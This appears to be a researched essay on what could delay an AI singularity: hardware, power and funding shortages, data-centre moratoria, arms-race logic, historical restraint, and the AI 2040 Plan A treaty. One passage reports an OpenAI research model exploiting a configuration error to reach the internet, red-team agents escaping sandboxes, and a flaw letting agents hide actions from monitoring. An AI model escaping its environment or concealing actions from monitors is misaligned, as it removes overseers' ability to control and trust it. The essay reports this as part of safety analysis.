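Officials can also learn about AI without public pressure. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look*. One reader in the White House could matter more than several thousand marchers, and he does not have to wait until voters care more about AI than about petrol prices. National-security professionals have also been changing their minds on their own. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, many said they had revised their predictions about AI within the previous few months. The survey closed before the summer's incidents, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

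But Vance's reading has had no visible effect on policy. The administration has continued to resist a slowdown, and Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Axios did describe the administration as having recently come round to the idea of AI safety, but other things could explain that, such as pressure from companies or the public, and there is no evidence that *AI 2027* caused it. The report could also make readers want to develop AI faster, because much of its plot concerns a race with China.

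Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, does not seem to expect much from this route either. When he presented *AI 2040*'s plan for a slowdown, he told Axios it was still worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

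## Delays that nobody chooses

Public concern has done little to slow AI development so far, but a war, a pandemic, or shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow it without anyone intending to delay a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, classified the ways an intelligence explosion might fail to happen, which helps to separate obstacles that would end the process from those that would only slow it.

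### Obstacles that would end the process

Chalmers's argument has three conditions. First, there must be some ability whose growth makes a system proportionately better at building systems with even more of it. Second, growth in that ability must also improve other abilities that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Third, people or machines must actually use it to build successors. Chalmers calls the corresponding failures structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles, and uses "defeater" only for manifestation obstacles.

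A structural obstacle would end the process. Human intelligence might already be close to the highest possible level, though Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. People might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or each gain might lead to a smaller one, which he considered perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. If every generation gained 10%, the 49th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

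A world with such limits could stay in the interim period indefinitely, with AI speeding up research a little. Chalmers doubted that returns would shrink like this. He argued that even among humans, fairly small differences in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what people design. But a comparison between two humans is weak evidence about systems far beyond human level. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that defences of the singularity, including Chalmers's, rest on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

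Correlation obstacles are less likely to be permanent. If AI became superhuman at programming but remained mediocre at science, it might still be able to program a separate system that was good at science. The run-up would then take longer, because each field would need its own systems.

Chalmers divided defeaters into motivational and situational ones. Motivational defeaters include people not wanting to build more intelligent machines, or preventing others from doing so. He thought these were the most likely defeaters, but was not sure that prevention could work indefinitely. Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages of resources. He noted that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because something such as energy becomes scarce, but he expected foreseeable supplies of energy and money to last for many generations of superhuman AI.

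Chalmers was thinking in centuries, so a ten-year shortage of chips would hardly affect his conclusion, but it could double a ten-year interim period. The practical limits of 2026 matter mainly because they could lengthen that period.

### Chips and memory

AI processors need very fast memory beside them, or they spend much of their time waiting for data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors. None of them can expand quickly. A new chip factory takes several years to build and equip, and memory manufacturers have reason to be cautious because earlier booms left them with too many factories and falling prices. A shortage could easily last two or three years, or longer if demand keeps growing as fast as supply.

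Clark passed on an argument that demand from AI could raise the price of computers tenfold. In Solomonoff's equations, a permanent tenfold rise in prices has the same effect as a permanent tenfold cut in spending, which roughly doubles the run-up if it comes at the start. A shortage that ended after three years would lengthen the run-up much less.

A chip shortage would lengthen the interim period while it lasted, but software would keep improving. Developers would accumulate knowledge they couldn't fully use without more chips, so progress might be unusually fast in the years after the shortage.

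### Electric power

Most data centres get their electricity from the public grid. Before connecting one, the grid operator has to check whether there are enough power lines and power stations to supply such a large customer. In Texas, large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts by August 2026, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Data centres accounted for about 90% of these requests.

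Companies probably won't build all of this, since one that doesn't know where it will get power has a reason to apply in several places. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, provisionally accepted 362 projects for its first study and excluded 373. The accepted projects asked for 191.8 gigawatts in total. That averages about 530 megawatts each, which is enough for some 130,000 Texas homes on a hot day. The accepted projects alone would triple the state's peak demand.

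On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres until ERCOT had audited them. ERCOT had planned to check the projects' paperwork while it studied the grid. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* explains that ERCOT now had to finish these checks, which it expected to take several months, before the study could go ahead. In September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres.

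The regulator resumed its permit reviews in November, though ERCOT was not due to report its full findings until 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. By then Abbott had lost his bid for re-election. CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium once she takes office in January. The interruption could therefore become much longer.

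The August pause did not apply to data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, to those that generate their own power, or to parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid (KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026)). It therefore did not reduce AI companies' computing power in 2026. Any effect would come when the delayed sites would otherwise have opened, probably a year or more later. If the audit removes projects that nobody intends to build, the others might connect sooner than they would have without the audit.

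A shortage of power can create a hardware overhang. If chip factories keep running while data centres wait for electricity, companies may accumulate chips they cannot power, and progress could jump when the connections arrive. The overhang is probably limited, because chips lose value as better ones appear and companies stop ordering what they cannot use. New power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so the shortage could last for most of a short interim period. Companies that build their own generators would avoid part of the delay.

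### Towns and states that refuse data centres

Few people who vote against a data centre are trying to delay a singularity. Politicians have responded quickly to their complaints. In May the governor of New York, Kathy Hochul, ruled out a moratorium on data centres, and in July she announced the country's first statewide one (WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026)). When four New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor and a growing number of legislators supported one, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

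Local governments have acted too. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that Californian communities had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June. In the November elections, Kansas voters adopted some of the strictest measures on any ballot, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The rules vary a lot in how much they cover and how long they last:

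| Place | Rule | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No new data centres of 50 megawatts or more | One year from July 2026 | WXXI News |
| Texas | No new connections to the main grid, with exceptions | From August 2026 until the audit is complete | Texas Public Radio |
| New Mexico (proposed) | No new large data centres | Possibly 18 months | KRWG |
| Oakland, California | No new approvals | 45 days from October 2026 | La Nación |
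| Kansas (one local measure) | No data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day | Ten years, unless voters reverse it | The New Republic |

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other counts run as high as 45. Some of the successful measures apply for only 180 days, and many cap electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, so Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the result when it describes them all as bans or halts. But a 25-megawatt cap is about a twentieth of the demand of the average project in ERCOT's first study, so it effectively bans the largest AI sites.

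These limits will take years to affect the supply of computing power. Voters in Sunbury, Ohio, banned data centres larger than 25 megawatts, which blocked a planned $2 billion Amazon site. According to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, Amazon had not intended to start building until 2028. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. Until new sites open elsewhere, owners of existing sites face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. The companies that lose most are therefore probably those that have not yet secured a site.

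Isolated refusals to host data centers delay some computing capacity but create little overhang, because the chips can go elsewhere. If refusals spread faster than companies could find new sites, they would lengthen the interim period. This could happen, since at least 15 other states are considering a ban or moratorium.

How long the opposition will last is uncertain. New York voters supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one, but only 2% of likely voters called data centres the most important issue in the governor's race. In a national exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). These results are compatible, because voters can consider data centres a major factor without ranking them first. The polls suggest that opposition is broad but might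 weaken if companies paid for their own power and electricity bills stopped rising.

### Money and slow adoption

Companies have to pay for data centres before they know how much the centres will earn. SpaceX, which received one of the first Texas permits after the pause, plans to spend $24 billion on a single site, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. That is most of the $30 billion Anthropic raised early in 2026. If the whole site wore out after six years, it would have to earn $4 billion a year to recover its cost, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. The building should last longer, but the chips may not.

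Chalmers was probably right that the world has enough money for many generations of AI, but it is much less certain that investors will keep lending it. If spending plans keep growing faster than revenue, companies will need more and more outside money, and lenders can change their minds within weeks. A gradual loss of confidence would lengthen the interim period, because companies would still buy computers, but fewer each year.

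Revenue depends partly on how quickly other businesses adopt AI. The share of American firms reporting AI use in answer to the same US Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take another four years and eight months to reach half of firms. Adoption rarely grows at a constant rate, and the share of firms is only a rough guide to revenue, because a few heavy users can spend more than thousands of occasional ones.

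Slow adoption reduces the money available for new computers, so it also tends to lengthen the run-up. It doesn't directly limit AI research, but it leaves ordinary firms with a growing number of tasks that AI could already do and isn't doing. If a recession or new competitors pushed many firms to adopt AI at once, job losses that would otherwise have been spread over several years could happen together. This would resemble an overhang, except that it would speed up social change rather than AI progress.

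### Experiments that take calendar time

Some research steps take a fixed time, however clever the researchers are. Suppose a new model takes eight months of design work, three months of training and one month of testing. If AI reduced the design work to nothing, the cycle would still take four months, so progress would be at most three times as fast.

Steps that take a fixed amount of time matter most near the end of the run-up to a singularity. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument, which Yudkowsky later marked as obsolete, that computing speed would double two years after AI reached human level, then again after another year, six months, three months and so on. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would take just under four years. If fixed steps made every doubling take at least four months, ten would take five years and ten months. The extra time would all come after the third doubling,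 when the remaining seven would otherwise have taken just under six months.

Fixed steps therefore lengthen the run-up where it would have been shortest. They also rule out an infinite number of doublings in a finite time. They build little overhang, because untested ideas waiting in a queue are much less useful than proven ones. The limit lasts as long as the steps do. Companies can shorten some steps, for example by training a model on more chips if they are available, but building a chip factory is much harder to speed up.

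### War, financial crisis and pandemic

A war over Taiwan would probably have the largest effect on chips. TSMC has built factories in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan. A blockade would soon stop even undamaged factories there, because they depend on imported materials, spare parts and foreign technicians. Replacing them elsewhere would take years, since a new factory needs specialised equipment that few companies make and engineers who know how to run it.

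Existing data centres would keep working, so AI research would continue on a nearly fixed stock of chips. If computing power is the bottleneck, this would postpone the singularity and lengthen the run-up, but software would keep improving in the meantime. The war could also push governments into a race. If five companies each held a fifth of a country's AI chips, a government that pooled them would give one project five times the computing power of any one company, without making new chips. The last part of the run-up might then be shorter, and the public would probably know less about it.

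Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. An informal discussion from around 2010 is weak evidence of what a government would do today, but the same reasoning would be even more tempting in a war.

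A financial crisis would affect chip factories indirectly, by stopping orders. Manufacturers would cancel their expansion plans, and supply could stay low for years after demand recovered. Spending on research and hardware would fall together, so a crisis would come closer to pure postponement than a blockade would. Some overhang is still likely. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, much of the fibre-optic cable from the boom lay unused, and internet companies later got cheap capacity from it. Bankrupt AI companies would similarly leave behind data centres that others could buy at a discount. If the government bought them because it considered AI too important to lose to China, the crisis could also turn a commercial race into a state-led one.

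A fairly short interruption during the Covid-19 pandemic had long effects. Car makers cancelled chip orders in 2020, demand for electronics then rose sharply, and the resulting shortage lasted about two years. A deadlier disease that kept skilled workers out of chip factories could do much more damage. But governments can speed up technology in an emergency. The United States paid companies to manufacture Covid vaccines before the trials had finished, and regulators authorised the first ones within a year of the virus's discovery. A government that expected AI to find treatments might fund it in the same way and give it first claim on the remaining chips.

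A still worse disaster might delay the singularity for generations or prevent it. In 2007 Vinge imagined a future of repeated catastrophes and recoveries, which he found much more plausible than a long golden age without a singularity. He admitted that people know almost nothing about how long such a recovery would take or whether it would be complete.

### Whether shortages have already slowed progress

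The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at a steady rate through 2026, which is fairly good evidence against claims that shortages have already slowed overall AI progress.

A steady rate could still be the result of two opposite effects. If AI helped other companies as much as METR found it helped Anthropic, it may have raised the overall rate while shortages lowered it. But METR's finding is also compatible with shortages having no effect. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so if Anthropic was catching up, the help it got from AI may not have raised the trend.

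The index also lags behind shortages. The models of 2026 ran on chips and power connections that companies had arranged in advance, often years before. The Texas pause and the November votes affect sites that have not opened yet, so if they slow progress, the index probably won't show it before 2028.

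## Slowing down on purpose

Governments and companies could also choose to slow AI development. Vinge argued in 1993 that this would not work. He thought that if a singularity is possible, it will happen even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it, because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

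He applied the same reasoning to safety measures. Engineers could build rules into a superhuman machine, but he thought that rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He still thought people had some influence because they were free to choose some of the starting conditions, and small things can set off an avalanche.

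Vinge's conclusion depends on three assumptions that are open to doubt: that the advantage is worth the danger, that rivals can soon build the technology themselves, and that no agreement can restrain them.

### Whether the race is worth winning

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, partly because they assumed that countries were in an arms race. She questioned the value of winning such a race. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains something, but if the first superhuman AI is likely to escape its makers' control, the winner loses too, and a country that understands this has no reason to hurry.

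A toy calculation shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a country values a safe victory at 100, a halt by both sides at 60, a safe victory by its rival at 20 and a loss of control at 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. Let $p$ be the chance that AI escapes control if anybody races. One country's expected results are then:

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
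|---|---|---|
| **It halts** | $60$ | $20(1-p)$ |
| **It races** | $100(1-p)$ | $60(1-p)$ |

If $p$ is 10%, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, as Vinge would expect. It gets 90 instead of 60 if the rival halts, and 54 instead of 18 if the rival races. If $p$ is 50%, racing against a rival that has halted brings 50 instead of 60, so neither country gains by breaking a halt. Each would still race if it thought the other was racing, because 30 is better than 10. With these values, a country gains by breaking a halt only if $p$ is below 40%, and an agreement then needs penalties as well as inspections. Above 40%, two countries that can check on each other have good reason to stop.

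A leader who thinks the risk from AI is small will race, even if the risk is large. In Rodriguez and Cox's interview, Kokotajlo says that under current conditions, AI will more likely than not turn on its makers. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to go off by accident and are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator at home. President Trump, however, called AI "almost completely good" in November 2026.

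A rival may also take longer to reach the singularity than is assumed. According to Kokotajlo, Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. Someone else might still reach it first, but possibly years later than the leader would have.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace listed many technologies that people have slowed or abandoned despite their value, including nuclear power, human cloning and some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. These cases show that people don't always build whatever is useful. But each had features that made restraint easier, and AI shares only some of them.

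In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them, as the feared accidents did not occur. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

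The researchers delayed a few experiments for months, which hardly delayed the technology. They could pause because few laboratories had the skills, most depended on public grants, and almost nobody had a product to sell. They also had a safer way to continue, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Few companies can train the most advanced AI models, which is a similar advantage. But those companies have investors and customers waiting, and experts don't agree that any AI equivalent of the weakened bacteria would work.

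Human cloning is a better counterexample to Vinge. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. Many countries ban it, though no binding global treaty does. The techniques were dangerous, as Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and most people found the idea repugnant. There was also little to gain. A government that cloned a brilliant physicist would wait more than twenty years to find out whether the clone became a physicist, while an AI company can see a return within months.

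This kind of restraint has limits, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui showed in 2018 when he announced that he had created gene-edited babies. He had ignored a widely shared norm, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The norm largely survived because his violation affected only a few children. If a single violation produced an uncontrolled superintelligence, punishing the person responsible would not help.

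Nuclear power shows that countries can hold back a valuable technology for decades without an international agreement. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Nuclear power stations, like AI data centres, are expensive, hard to hide and need licences. But other countries kept building reactors, and China became the largest builder. The countries that stopped could tolerate this because they could get the same electricity from coal and gas. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute for it.

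None of these cases involved a decisive military advantage. Biological weapons come closer, and their history is more discouraging. The United States renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. But the treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. An AI treaty would need inspections from the beginning.

### What people tried in 2026

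Campaigners had been asking for a slowdown for years. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, people inside AI companies began to ask for one too, and some companies briefly stopped work.

By late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to deliberately pace automated AI development. Their request is partly in line with Vinge's argument, since a company that slows down alone may only lose its place. The employees therefore wanted governments to slow every company down.

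The companies stopped some work voluntarily. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

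On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need the consent of other companies and countries. Companies that agreed to delay better products might break competition law unless the government approved the agreement.

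Eight days later OpenAI had to stop again, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company suspended training and internal use of its most capable models until 1 October, a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before training resumed.

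The public learned on 23 October that the pause had ended three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

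These pauses disprove the strongest version of Vinge's claim, since companies in fierce competition did stop valuable work without a law or a promise from their rivals. But they stopped to repair faults, not to limit the pace of progress, and 11 days is only 3% of a year. A company can stop for that long without losing its position, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year.

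Critics suspect, plausibly, that calls for a slowdown serve the companies that make them. A company near the front would keep its position if everyone slowed down, would save money on training, and might benefit from rules that newcomers could not afford to follow. Xi's complaint about a "Cold War playbook" suggests a similar suspicion between countries, because a slowdown that preserved the present order would suit the leading country. A reasonable test is whether a company accepts terms that hurt it. Letting evaluators in hurts a company somewhat, though Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR found. Publishing training methods would hurt a company far more. A self-interested proposal can still be good, so the suspicion is a reason to look closely at the terms.

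The government's response focused more on supervising AI companies than on slowing them down. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may improve its models.

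### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi had met in Washington a few days before the accord. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and did not want to open the technology up to China.

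On 10 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Direct warnings could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped AI agent from one country attacked the other's computers, but they would not make an escape less likely.

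The leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This is broader than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese state news agency described Xi's position more vaguely, as a wish to keep AI under human control.

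The APEC summit in Shenzhen produced no limit on AI development. The leaders adopted a joint outlook and documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump told them in a speech that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The dispute over American restrictions on chip sales remained unresolved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

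At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that let each side station inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. Rivals can therefore go from a vague statement to intrusive inspections fairly quickly if both want to. In 2026 the three leaders had not made an equivalent statement about superintelligence.

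### How Plan A would work

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes what a much more ambitious agreement might look like. Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario on 9 July 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

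In 2029, an American president proposes the deal and China accepts. China shares the fear of losing control and is also behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither country trusts the other, so the plan has to work even if both cheat as much as they can.

Controlling new chips is the easiest part. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check.

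Next, the governments would have to locate the chips that already exist. AI computing power is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100 equivalents would declare their holdings first. Within a year, anyone with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100 equivalents, would have to do the same. Inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records and satellite images, and governments would offer money and an amnesty to anyone who reported hidden chips.

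Alexander reports the group's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario itself, according to Hamamoto, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

The record of American export controls makes both figures look optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and through intermediaries in South-East Asia.

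But smugglers are hiding these chips from American officials, not necessarily from Chinese ones. If China signed the deal, it would have a reason to declare enough of them to satisfy inspectors. The quantities are also small compared with the future stock. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001% of the world total, that total is 280 million, and Epoch's central estimate would be about 0.24% of it. So although smuggling shows that sales records are unreliable, it isn't evidence that a country could hide enough chips to catch up.

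Once inspectors have found the chips, the owners move them to licensed data centres that both countries can audit. The monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop, so a crude rule applies for the first year, under which companies may keep running existing models but may not train new ones.

Research restarts in 2030 under a shared ceiling on capability. American and Chinese companies can train models up to the ceiling, and the two governments raise it for both countries at the same time. Companies have to publish nearly all their research, including how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties in a model, and dozens of companies in other countries can catch up.

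In 2035, when the best systems match top human experts in every field, the governments stop allowing more capable ones. The group thinks people can still keep AI systems at this level inside guarded data centres, with systems from different developers monitoring each other. These systems then work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. In the scenario, they make enough progress by 2040 for governments to let companies proceed carefully to superintelligence. If they did not, the halt could continue.

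The plan allows the world's computing power to grow to the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034, more than 200 times the 280 million implied for the start of the deal. If the deal broke down, the race would restart with a huge stock of hardware ready to use. Kokotajlo recognises this danger, and his group proposes making the new hardware easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory.

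A threat to destroy hardware may be more believable than a nuclear threat, because destroying hardware is much less terrible than destroying cities. But it could become less believable with time. By 2035 in the scenario, machines do about 85% of all work, measured by economic value. A government that destroyed most of the data centres would wreck the world economy, including its own, so a rival might bet that it wouldn't.

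### Work and growth during the slowdown

Even with the slowdown in *AI 2040*, growth would feel extremely fast. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, which would take nearly 14 years at its usual rate of around 3%. Later, countries agree to limit growth to 100% a year. Alexander explains that they need a limit because if two economies started at the same size and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years and could overpower its rival.

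Most people lose their jobs as the share of work done by AI and robots rises from about 20% in 2032 to 85% in 2035. Companies pay for permits to run computers and robots, and the American government distributes most of the money to its citizens. In the version online in October, as summarized by Hamamoto, each adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People outside the United States get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. The group calls this a concession to political reality and does not consider it fair.

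These figures come from the group's own economic model, and the group has revised them since July. It says it is confident only in the broad picture of very rapid growth, and even that has critics. Hamamoto cites James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, who seriously doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in a year and asks whether people would accept so few jobs.

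Plan A's central idea does not need growth that fast. If growth were 5% a year, governments could still inspect data centres and raise a shared ceiling, but they would have much less money to compensate people who lost their jobs, and the slowdown would be harder to defend politically. Slower growth would probably also mean fewer lost jobs, so there would be less compensation to pay.

### Cheaper training and stricter treaties

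Chip inspections become less useful as training gets more efficient. If training a dangerous system took 100,000 chips today, in ten years it would take about 42,000 at the lowest rate of progress that Tadepalli considered, 9% a year, but only about one at the high rate, a factor of 3.2 a year. Inspectors can find a building that holds 42,000 chips, but not every computer that contains one.

Alexander accepts that such deals will become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, which he thinks is a few decades away at most. Plan A tries to gain time by steering companies towards larger computers and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. If most efficiency improvements help only at very large scale, as some research suggests, a small hidden project would gain less from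 them than the high rate of improvement implies.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that the plan would still let researchers share discoveries, which he considered the most dangerous activity. He wanted laws against spreading advanced knowledge of machine learning, like those that protect military secrets. Another commenter objected that if only inspectors from both countries learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it secretly. A member of the group replied that restricting speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

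The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI research and track chips. Governments would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed safely, but people could keep using AI applications that are already safe. The draft bans any training that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what outside experts think GPT-4 needed in 2022, and this limit would not rise over time. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

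The low limits make cheating slow. An H100 in practice performs roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so someone with 16 of them would have to run them continuously for about five years to reach the ban's threshold. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, which could eventually make 16 chips dangerous.

Plan A describes a similar shutdown, called Plan S, and says it might be better than the plan it recommends. Plan S is simpler, so regulators are less likely to get it wrong. The main argument for Plan A instead is that a shutdown would probably collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with little progress on alignment. Cheating would also matter more under a shutdown. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would hardly matter beside billions of legal ones, but it might give its owner a real lead if everyone else's hardware had stayed the same.

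The choice therefore depends on how long governments could keep a ban in place. If they could do so for thirty years, the stricter treaty would avoid the risk of building human-level systems before anybody knows how to align them. If political support would fade after ten years, those years would be better used for research with the help of capable AI.

Either treaty gives its enforcers a lot of power. Under Plan A, governments decide who may own advanced chips and how capable a model may be. Each country regulates its own companies, and foreign inspectors look for governments that race ahead, not for governments that mistreat their citizens. Publishing the values that companies train into their models would make some abuses easier to see. But other countries would have only a semi-official voice, so it is much less clear who could restrain Washington and Beijing if they acted together.

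The stricter treaty intrudes more on private life. A small company or university group might own sixteen chips, and a ban on research has to cover what scientists work on and publish. As training gets cheaper, enforcing any treaty means monitoring more people. Alexander admits that stopping this trend completely could require measures that look authoritarian, which is one reason he wants the slowdown to finish within a decade or two.

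### Whether anyone would sign

Even if cheating on a deal could be detected, the American and Chinese governments would both still have to want the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Trump reacted as Friedman describes when he refused to open the technology up to China because the United States is "leading by a lot".

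Kokotajlo's group is not optimistic either. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the group's estimate of the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, while Hamamoto found 3–15% in the group's comparison of possible plans. All five authors who gave estimates in that comparison considered an almost unrestrained race the most likely course, with probabilities from 25% to 50%. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted Plan A.

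A frightening incident could make agreement easier. The scenario relies on several such incidents and on an American president with unusual foresight. Kokotajlo thinks the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better model for cooperation than a single treaty. Their officials coordinated constantly although the countries had recently been enemies and the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. But a common enemy was already attacking both countries, and many politicians do not yet see AI as that kind of threat.

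In August the group suggested that the United States could start alone and invite China to join later. Its tentative proposals include a temporary pause, a risk limit that outside assessors would enforce, and a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The nine-month rule would directly weaken the feedback that METR found at Anthropic.

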